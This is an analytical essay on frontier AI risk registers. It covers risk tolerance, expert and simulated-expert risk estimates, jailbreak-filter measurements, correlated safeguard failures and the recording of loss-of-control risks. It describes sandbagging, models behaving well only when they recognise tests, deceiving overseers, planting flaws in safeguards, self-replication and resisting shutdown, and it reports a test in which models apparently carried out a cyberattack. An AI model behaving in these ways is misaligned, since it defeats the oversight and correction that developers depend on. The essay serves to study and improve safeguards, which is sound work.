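| Review triggers | New version or tool; result above 12 hours; new jailbreak; AI-assisted attack on any water company; otherwise every three months |
| History | 3 March: opened. 12 March: cloud route suspended by the head of cyber safety, because residual risk exceeded the tolerance |

The tolerance in this entry is a share of the company's total tolerance, which Campos and colleagues describe as a budget that the company can divide between capabilities and their associated scenarios. Without a record of each share, staff could approve twelve scenarios that each fell below 1% without noticing that the company had exceeded its total.

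The company in the example passes because it compares its central estimate of 0.08% with its limit of 0.1%. The top of the experts' range is 0.5%, five times the limit. A company that required the whole range to be below the limit would have to restrict the other two routes as well. Campos and colleagues say that estimates after safeguards must stay below the tolerance, but they don't say which part of the range to compare with it. The company would need to decide this before it sees the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose the rule that allows a release.

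### Can experts supply the numbers?

SaferAI has tried to produce estimates of this kind. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that considered one step of an attack on a large American company, creating and deploying malware. The researchers told experts that a criminal group without AI succeeds at this step 25% of the time, then showed them five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

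The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These estimates link a benchmark to a step in an attack, but the evidence is thin, since only seven experts answered all the questions in a two-hour workshop and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The width of the 40–65% range matters more now that models have reached the top of Cybench.

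In the later cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them and a second round after a discussion. At that rate, a register with 12 scenarios would need 600 estimates per expert, and the company would have to repeat much of the work whenever a benchmark stopped being useful.

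The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's might reasonably give a wider range. The researchers scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 being a perfect match, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for the same factor without AI.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. That gap is far larger than the difference between 0.08%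 and 0.1% in the invented entry. Simulated experts would make a large register affordable, but this result suggests they could also make it understate the risk.

Both studies also assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, so they estimate something close to inherent risk. They do not estimate how much a filter or a security level reduces that risk, which is the other half of the mapping that Campos and colleagues propose. How to measure that reduction is a separate problem, as is whether a benchmark measures the right ability at all.

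The simulations also estimate average yearly damage, which is not the kind of number the tolerance requires. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $500 million, so the average yearly damage is $5 million. If every expert knew this exactly, every run of the simulation would give $5 million and none would give $500 million, despite the 1% chance of that loss. The spread in the results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that this probably understates the total risk when rare events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

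Campos and colleagues had already conceded that the field did not understand how frontier AI could cause harm in enough detail for developers to set the thresholds. They also wrote that current methods could not rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance, and that no process could yet give strong assurance about a model with dangerous capabilities.

The proposal has had little outside assessment. Ziosi and colleagues list the framework among several independent efforts to adapt risk management to frontier AI, but their survey excludes recording and reporting, so it does not evaluate the register. Henry Papadatos, one of the framework's lead writers, also worked on that survey. SaferAI led the later quantified studies, so they are more attempts to make its approach work than independent tests of it.

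Numbers still have an advantage over ratings like "moderate" because they are easier to check afterwards. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but annual losses barely change, there is reason to review the estimate. Numbers also help people see exactly where they disagree. For example, they might agree on how often attacks would succeed but not on how many groups would attack. It is harder to learn from the outcome, though, because AI models and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

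A company could use less precise figures in the meantime. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to rate likelihood in bands that each span orders of magnitude, which would probably suit most entries better than a figure like 0.08%. They also describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues on how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. A company could use this work to decide which safeguard to improve first, though it does not give a probability to compare with a risk tolerance.

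### Who should set the tolerance?

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation. The developer earns money by releasing the model, so it has a conflict of interest if it also decides how much risk other people should bear. People who lose their water supply in an attack, for example, may never have used the model.

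Developers currently set their own risk tolerance, even under the EU Code. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already define a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, but most outsiders can't see it. As a temporary measure, they want each developer to state its tolerance, consult the public, seek guidance from regulators, and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

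Stating a tolerance would be an improvement, but a developer could still choose one that lets it proceed. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so a company that knows its model's test results and safeguards can work out the tolerance it needs. The invented entry therefore gives the date when the company set its tolerance. An outsider who could see that date would know whether the company set it before or after the tests.

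The numbers also involve a judgement about what society should accept. A 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure, which Campos and colleagues use only to show the format, would mean about one such event every ten years. Many people would find that unacceptable, while others might accept it if the benefits were large enough, and better estimates of the risk would not settle that disagreement.

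Aviation authorities can compare their limits with decades of flights and accidents, but there is little data on harm from advanced AI, so a regulator that set a 1% limit could not easily check whether a company had met it. The regulator might do better to start by specifying how companies should state their tolerances, including the type of harm, the period and the treatment of uncertainty. It could then compare companies' figures before imposing a limit of its own.

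Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. If five developers each used a full 1% budget and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one major loss in a year would be about 4.9%. Only a regulator, or an agreement between companies, could keep the total at 1% by dividing it among the developers.

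## How do test results and safeguards connect to an entry?

The invented entry for an attack on a water company gives an inherent risk of 0.8% a year and a residual risk of 0.08%. It cites hacking tests, jailbreak tests, expert estimates and a security audit, but only the expert estimates are about risk. The rest measure a model or its safeguards. Using those measurements to estimate the yearly chance that a town loses its water takes several inferences, and any of them can be wrong even if every test was sound.

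### From a score to a risk

A test result supports a claim about what the model can do, and that claim informs a step in a risk scenario. The scenario's inherent risk is its risk before safeguards, and its residual risk is what remains after accounting for their effect. The table shows these links for the water company.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes half of the 10-hour hacking tasks, so it can find and exploit flaws at that level | Testers brought out its full ability, and the tasks were new to it | Too few attempts, poor tools, refusals, or tasks that leaked into the training data |
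| So a criminal group could use it to get into a water company's network | The network resembles the test, and the group can use the model as well as the testers did | Real networks have alarms, defenders and odd old equipment |
| So the inherent risk is 0.8% a year | Experts can judge how many groups would try and how the other steps would go | The hard step is one that nobody tested |
| The safeguards cut that risk tenfold | The testers were as persistent as criminals, and the filters cover all traffic | Criminals keep trying, or steal an account or the weights |
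| So the residual risk is 0.08% a year | The evidence still fits the version and route in use | A new jailbreak, a new tool or a changed filter setting |

Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot express risk by themselves. They find little guidance on how to use test results in a risk model. A model with unremarkable general scores can still be risky because of a specific tendency, the way people deploy it, or the scale of its use, according to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

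The fourth inference is easy to get wrong. In the invented entry, the claimed reduction in risk from the filters is only tenfold, even though just 0.4% of jailbreak attempts succeed on the developer's own app. That is more believable than the 250-fold reduction the success rate might suggest, because criminals can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, a group that tried 100 times would have about a 33% chance of getting through. On the cloud route, where 3% of attempts succeed, the chance would be about 95%.

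Limiting the number of attempts can help as much as improving the filter. If monitoring closed the group's account after 20 attempts and the group could not open another, its chance of success on the app would fall from 33% to about 8%. These figures are only a guide because they assume that attempts are independent, and a jailbreak that works once will often work again. Still, a success rate per attempt is of little use for judging risk unless the entry also estimates how many attempts an attacker gets.

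A successful jailbreak may also leave an attacker with a less capable model than the one testers evaluated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper about Anthropic's filters, company researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but 32.3% and 49% under two different jailbreaks. They warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability, so it would be unwise to count this loss as a safeguard.

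### What the Code asks of the evidence

Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to evaluate a model with methods that are at least state of the art and that suit both the model and the risk. They also have to do some open-ended testing, to look for behaviour that nobody expected. Appendix 3 sets three standards for the evaluations in a full assessment:

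- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate in the test setting. Companies can support it with large samples, repeated runs, and checks that the test data did not end up in training.
- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can record how its test environment differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

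Internal validity and reproducibility mostly support the first inference in the table, and external validity supports the second. The Code requires state-of-the-art risk modelling and estimation for the third inference but gives little detail on what that involves.

During elicitation, testers have to match the skill of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the tools the model is likely to have in use, so the wording of an entry affects the test. If the scenario names a criminal group, testers have to push the model as hard as that group could, whereas naming "amateurs" would set a lower standard. Under the appendix, testers also need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They need engineering support to spot bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and the Code considers at least 20 business days of testing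 appropriate for most risks and methods.

Appendix 3.3 requires a company to test its safeguards under attack, and to test them in more depth the more its acceptance decision depends on them. The company also has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. In the water company entry, the filters account for most of the tenfold reduction, so they need much more testing than a safeguard whose loss would still leave the risk within the AI company's tolerance.

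The Model Report's comparison of risk with and without safeguards is fair only if both measurements use the same conditions. For example, a model might solve a task on 20% of single attempts without safeguards and 10% with them. If testers give it five attempts without safeguards but only one with them, its success rates are 67% and 10%, and the safeguards appear to cut success almost sevenfold. With five attempts in both cases, the rates are 67% and 41%.

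### Tests that no longer give an answer

Models have saturated hacking benchmarks, meaning that their scores have reached the top. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's second report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated too. This weakens any rating that depends on showing that a model cannot yet do the work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

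Weak elicitation is harder to notice than saturation because the score still looks informative. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have, and that small changes in wording can shift the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's requirements. It looks for details such as flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in hacking tests, or results over five attempts in weapons tests. The comparison relies on what companies disclose, so a company that tested thoroughly but reported little would look worse than it was.

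A model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform, which is often called sandbagging. The Code includes this in its definition of deception. Sandbagging would make a capability score too low. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, tests of its conduct would make it look better behaved than it is.

Test results can be much weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose testers run 200 realistic scenarios and see no misconduct. This result is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If the model recognised 180 of the scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 20 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the true rate could be as high as 14%.

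Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its tests relies partly on the model's continuity with earlier ones, which weakens with every large jump in capability. A register could at least record how many of a test's transcripts contain signs that the model recognized it was being tested, and give the result as a range.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Developers protect a model with several safeguards at once. They fall roughly into five layers:

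- Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests.
- Input and output filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers, block dangerous requests and answers.
- Monitoring looks for misuse across conversations, often afterwards, so that staff can close accounts or investigate.
- Access limits restrict who can use the model or its riskier functions, for example through identity checks.
- Security of the weights stops people from taking the model and running it without the other layers.

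For the last of these, signatories to the Code have to plan at least for insiders and for outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who already have substantial attack infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. These help the company find and repair holes in the layers that block attacks, so a register should probably record how quickly they work. If testers find four serious holes a year and each takes five days to close, the filters have a known hole for about 20 days, or roughly 5% of the year.

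Few of these layers belong to a single entry. The table shows which ones matter for three invented entries.

| Safeguard | Criminals attack a water company | An individual seeks a biological weapon | The model tampers with its developer's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes, of internal use |
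| Access limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the systems the model can reach |
| Security of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model could copy itself out |

Experts also expect some safeguards to reduce several risks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN weapons, and discrimination. For each risk, between 51% and 84% agreed that input and output filtering would effectively reduce it. These are opinions, and only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. The survey also assumed that companies would carry out the measures well, but a register needs evidence that they do.

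Someone who steals the model's weights avoids the filters, monitoring and access limits all at once, and can try to train away the refusals. If half of the water company's 0.08% residual risk came from theft of the weights, even perfect filters would leave a risk of 0.04%.

### Two layers that each miss 5%

The argument for using several layers of safeguards, often called defence in depth, is that their failure rates multiply if they fail independently. If two independent filters each miss 5% of harmful attempts, both miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times.

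Now suppose that a fifth of each filter's failures are shared, perhaps because the developer trained both on the same examples. These shared failures let one attempt in 100 past both filters. Each filter also misses 4% of attempts independently, so both miss another 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. The total is 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% for fully independent filters. An attacker would need about 86 attempts on average instead of 400.

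| Arrangement (each layer misses 5%) | Harmful attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| One layer | 5% |
| Two layers, independent | 0.25% |
| Two layers, a fifth of failures shared | 1.16% |
| Three layers, independent | 0.0125% |
| Three layers, a fifth of failures shared by all | 1.01% |
| Two independent layers, but 2% of traffic bypasses both | 2.2% |
| Two independent stages that must both flag an attempt to block it | 9.75% |

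Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps, because the total cannot fall below the shared 1%. Finding and fixing the shared cause would help much more.

The row on bypassed traffic is needed because a filter's miss rate applies only when the filter is running. The 2% is invented, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months.

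The last row matters because some developers arrange filters in stages to save money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a design in which a cheap filter reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a stronger one, which makes the decision. An attempt that fools either filter gets through, so the two together are weaker than the stronger one alone. The researchers compensated by setting the cheap filter to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A register that counted the two filters as independent layers would greatly overstate the protection they provide.

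Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attempts, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each miss 5% of cases, a combined miss rate of 1.16% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.19 between their misses. That correlation would look weak in most fields, but it makes the combined miss rate more than four times the 0.25% expected from multiplying the two rates.

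### Do real layers fail together?

Older software engineering research gives a reason to expect shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. The paper also cites a test by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently.

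Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it happens. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed rules with four AI models acting as judges, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, which was about 1.3 for these two judges. By contrast, 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

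A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value. Yang added an extra pack of rules that cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges together had already stopped every additional action it caught. An entry could therefore list a one-fifth drop in misses as progress when the residual risk had not changed.

The definition of a miss also changed the results. When Yang counted "refer to a human" as a miss, adding the rules to sets of three judges caught 86 more cases in total, while adding a fourth judge caught 22 more. When Yang counted it as a catch, the figures were 31 and 21. Whether a referral counts as a catch depends on whether somebody is there to read it, so the entry should record who reads referrals.

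Yang's single-author study did not include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and some of the rules had been patched after failing on the same cases. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if two layers fail almost independently on a fixed list, someone looking for a gap in both may still find one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers who adapted. They put seven safeguards around two small, older open models and attacked each safeguard separately. Pairs of safeguards failed on the same harmful requests about as consistently as two runs of the same attack did with no safeguard. Much of the overlap occurred because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The study could not show that any pair was a particularly good or bad combination.

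It did find that a safeguard's strength depends heavily on the attack. The best of the seven safeguards, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut the attackers' success from 74% to 3%. Against another kind of attack, which had a thirtieth of the budget, it let through 19%. Another safeguard distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in ordinary conditions, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it stopped none of the attacks.

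Estimates that combined separate tests of each safeguard also understated how many attacks would get through the full set, in every case where the data allowed a comparison. In one test, the full set refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Large commercial models may behave differently, but it still makes sense for developers of any size to test the safeguards together, using attackers who know which ones are in place, and to record the result in the entry.

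### Measurements of filters in commercial use

Cunningham and colleagues give some of the most detailed public figures for filters that a frontier developer built for its own products. They invited people to find jailbreaks that would work across eight dangerous questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions that were, by their scoring, at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

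| Filter design | Serious jailbreaks | Test queries | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads each answer with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, cheap then strong | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The newer designs look about twice as good, but the counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance roughly a fifth of the time. The oldest filters also protected a different model, though the researchers do not think this mattered much, and the two-stage test used different questions and rewards.

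The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the system Anthropic had published earlier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to a model without safeguards. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one such jailbreak per 570 hours of similar effort, or around 14 weeks of work for one person, which a determined group could put in.

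Experts working outside the bounty programme did break the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated system that Anthropic built for its Roadmap goal was tested on eight questions against three generations of biological weapons filters. It beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties had taken weeks to months. A control indicator measured in hours of human effort, such as "nobody broke it in 1,000 hours", therefore needs to specify what tools the testers had.

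A filter's measured performance also depends on how strictly the developer sets it. Anthropic describes a safety margin around dangerous requests, where the filter blocks some harmless requests as a precaution. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin should catch more attacks but annoy more customers, and a company under commercial pressure could narrow it without changing the filter. The test result in an entry is therefore out of date as soon as the margin changes.

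Developers often use another AI model as a grader to decide whether each attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of grader can materially change the conclusion, and that answers that are ambiguous rather than outright refusals are the hardest to classify. Small grading errors matter a great deal when successes are rare. If 0.4% of attempts succeed and the grader wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.4%. The invented company would then reject a filter that meets its 0.5% limit. A grader that misses real successes is more dangerous because it could lead the company to accept a filter that exceeds the limit.

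All the figures for commercial filters come from Anthropic's own staff. The company has reason to test the filters rigorously, because it could be blamed for a weak one, but it also chose the questions, the scoring and what to publish.

### When one failure affects many entries

Developers can use METR's template framework, which has sections on choosing suitable evaluations, running them rigorously and assessing how well safeguards work. Vanschoren lists benchmarks for the Code's specified risks and describes the field as fairly mature for cyberattacks and at an early stage for manipulation. He also describes general tools such as Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, and AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of harm and keeps some prompts private so developers cannot prepare for them. He suggests reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that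 pass a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields.

These tools help a company choose and run tests, but they don't connect a result to a residual risk. Like model versions and access routes, each piece of evidence can have its own record, linked to every entry that depends on it. The invented record below is for the jailbreak tests in the water company entry.

| Field | Invented evidence record |
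|---|---|
| Number and date | J-31, 5 March 2026 |
| Claim | At most 0.5% of jailbreak attempts succeed |
| What was tested | Model version 3.2 with filter version 7 at its standard setting; older filter on the cloud route |
| Effort | 40 testers, 1,000 hours, automated tools allowed |
| Grader | AI model with written criteria; staff checked 200 of its decisions |
| Result | App and direct connection: 40 successes in 10,000 attempts (0.4%). Cloud route: 150 in 5,000 (3%) |
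| Shared weaknesses | Input and output filters trained on the same examples |
| Entries that rely on it | All 12 cyberattack entries; two on biological weapons |
| No longer valid if | The model, filter or setting changes; a new jailbreak appears; staff find traffic that the filter does not cover |

The record should state the versions that ran, not just the ones the testers requested. Yang found that one judge's answers had come from a different model version than requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the version logged for each call.

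An entry relies on several safeguards and tests, each of which supports several entries. Twelve cyberattack entries and five layers of safeguards can have up to 60 links between them, too many for staff to remember, so the links should be kept in a database that staff can search. When someone breaks the filter, staff can look up J-31 and reopen all 14 entries that rely on it.

They need to consider the 14 entries together. Suppose each of the 12 cyberattack entries has an inherent risk of 0.8% a year and a residual risk of 0.08%, with the filter providing almost all of the reduction. The residual risks add up to 0.96%, just under the company's 1% tolerance for all cyberattacks. If the filter stops working, the total could be as high as 9.6%, although each entry on its own would still be below 1%.

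## How should poorly understood risks be recorded?

The water company entry could hold numbers because experts can say something about each step of the attack. Criminals have broken into company networks for decades, and people can argue about how much a model would help them. There is much less evidence about loss of control, which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has never happened on a large scale, so there is no accident record. Researchers disagree about how it would happen, and the Code's list of possible origins ranges from deception to self-replication. There is also no agreed measure of how close a particular model is to causing it.

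If a company leaves a poorly understood risk out of its register until the science improves, readers cannot tell whether staff considered and dismissed it or never thought of it. Any calculation of the company's overall risk would also count it as zero, which is a very confident estimate for something experts disagree about.

### When can a company leave a risk out?

Campos and colleagues ask developers to start from published lists of risks and to leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Developers must also justify and document each exclusion. It can be easy to show that a risk doesn't apply. For example, a model that produces only text cannot generate a fake video. Agreement that a risk is negligible is much harder to find. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on frontier AI, which they attribute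 to the pace of change. A developer that followed the rule strictly could therefore exclude very few risks, so its register would be long.

Cohere left self-replicating AI out of its framework because the research was immature. Under the rule that Campos and colleagues propose, immature research would be a reason to keep the risk in.

The EU Code leans towards including poorly understood risks. In recital (g), signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. They also recognise that they should consider adoption and research trends when identifying risks, so they should not dismiss a risk just because today's model cannot cause it. But the recital does not specify what precaution requires, which could be anything from extra monitoring to a halt.

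Loss of control is one of the Code's four specified risks, so signatories always have to list it. Measure 4.1 lets companies use another acceptance criterion when capability tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the specified risks. A signatory therefore has to define a measurable tier for loss of control, even though there is no agreed way to measure it. It would probably choose a stand-in, such as how often the model gets round monitoring in a test. In a register, that tier would look as well founded as the hours of hacking work in the water company entry, so the loss of control entry should also state how weak the link to actual harm is.

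OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is an example of precaution when a measure does exist. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for hacking. It paused part of the work on the model without having classified it as Critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the pause to 7 August. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025 when its models became more capable in biology.

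"Cannot rule out" would be a useful status in any register because it lets a company act before the evidence is complete. It works less well for loss of control than for hacking. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking and tests to compare with it, but nobody has settled which result would confirm or rule out a loss of control.

### OpenAI's two classes

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework divides risks into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. A tracked risk must meet all five of the framework's criteria, including that the capability can be measured.

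Research Categories could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. Some need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. OpenAI lists five Research Categories and gives a potential response for each.

| Research Category | What the model might do | Potential response |
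|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real conditions | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
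| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or plant flaws in safeguard code | Require the case for the safeguards to hold despite this |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

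The first four rows cover much of what the Code calls loss of control. Splitting it up makes sense because researchers can study replication and deception separately. In 2025, OpenAI divided the model autonomy category from its previous framework into three. It made self-improvement a tracked risk with its own tests, but judged the threat models for the other two parts too immature for the same treatment.

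Unlike the other risks, sandbagging is mainly a reason to doubt other entries, so it may fit better in a register as an assumption attached to every capability test than as a separate entry.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of each Research Category and considers whether the evidence justifies changing its class. The framework does not specify review dates or what finding would promote a risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether self-replication is still a Research Category because the evidence is reassuring or because nobody has reviewed it recently.

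The Hugging Face attack shows that a watch list can name the right kind of behaviour without preventing it. In April 2025 OpenAI gave a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy, and in July 2026 its models carried out something very similar during a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity was the only category in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards applied to large-scale internal deployment, and it is unclear whether a test would have counted.

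OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked class to the research class in 2025. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that obstacles such as access to fissile material remain. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons. A nuclear weapon could do more damage than most of the risks in either class, so OpenAI's classes partly reflect how well it can study a risk. A register with two classes should explain this, or readers will assume that the second class is less dangerous.

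The classes may be changed or dropped, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had described that framework as still the foundation when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and Californian law.

### Anthropic's "substantial uncertainty"

A company can also give an uncertain risk a full entry that states the uncertainty. In February 2026 Anthropic rated new chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It called the threat model inherently uncertain and hard to connect to tests, and said it had not yet worked out in detail what kinds of help from a model would matter most.

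The test results were mixed. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs, but Anthropic considered this a weak signal because it was unclear what score would be dangerous. The model also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. However, in a trial of how much the model helped PhD-level experts work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, the average result contained 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic rules out the dangerous capability when there are 1.8 or more.

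Anthropic's rating also depends on a chain of events in which a well-resourced group tries to build such a weapon, succeeds, and then releases it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Small disagreements about the probability of each step can change the total a lot. Many people would call both 10% and 30% "unlikely", but three steps at 10% each give a 0.1% chance overall, while three at 30% each give 2.7%, which is 27 times higher.

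The rating is more honest than a plain "low", but it does not show how wide the uncertainty is or what finding would change the rating. The chapter also reports that Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the uses that might help with new weapons, because doing so could hold back useful research in the life sciences. Anthropic was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth the drawbacks. This amounts to accepting the risk for now, so the register entry should record who accepted it and until when.

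Anthropic treats another uncertain risk as a caveat. By building powerful models, it may help other developers build them faster, for example by showing investors that AI can make money. This could leave less time for safety research and regulation. Anthropic's work could also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Anthropic says it isn't obvious which effect is larger, and it promises to keep assessing the question but gives no date. A register can include this risk if the estimated range is allowed to extend to a reduction in risk. The entry would at least have an owner and a review date.

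### A risk between 0.001% and 1% a year

Suppose a company wants to record the risk that a model copies its weights to outside computers, keeps running there, and eventually causes 10,000 deaths. The company asks several experts for the yearly probability, and their answers range from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold difference.

The Code allows signatories to express risk as a matrix that combines levels of probability and severity, but each entry has to go into one cell. For catastrophic harm, this company's matrix rates a probability below 0.01% a year as "medium", 0.01% to 0.1% as "high", and anything above that as "extreme". The experts' answers cover all three ratings, yet the company has to choose a single figure.

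| Figure chosen | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.001% | 0.1 | Medium |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.03% | 3 | High |
| Average, if every order of magnitude is equally likely | 0.14% | 14 | Extreme |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 0.5% | 50 | Extreme |
| Highest estimate | 1% | 100 | Extreme |

The geometric midpoint is about 32 times the lowest estimate and 1/32 of the highest. The average in the next row is (1% − 0.001%) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.14%. All three middle figures are defensible summaries of the same answers, but they lead to two different ratings. If the company's tolerance for this risk were 0.1% a year, the geometric midpoint would be within it but the average would exceed it.

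A single score also hides the difference between this risk and a well-understood one. Based on decades of records, an industrial accident of the same severity might have a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of happening each year, which also rates as "high". The company should spend money on better safeguards against both, but for the runaway model it should also spend some on finding out whether the risk is closer to 0.001% or 1%.

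The invented entry below keeps the range.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | LC-02: model copies itself out of the company's control |
| Class | Watch list |
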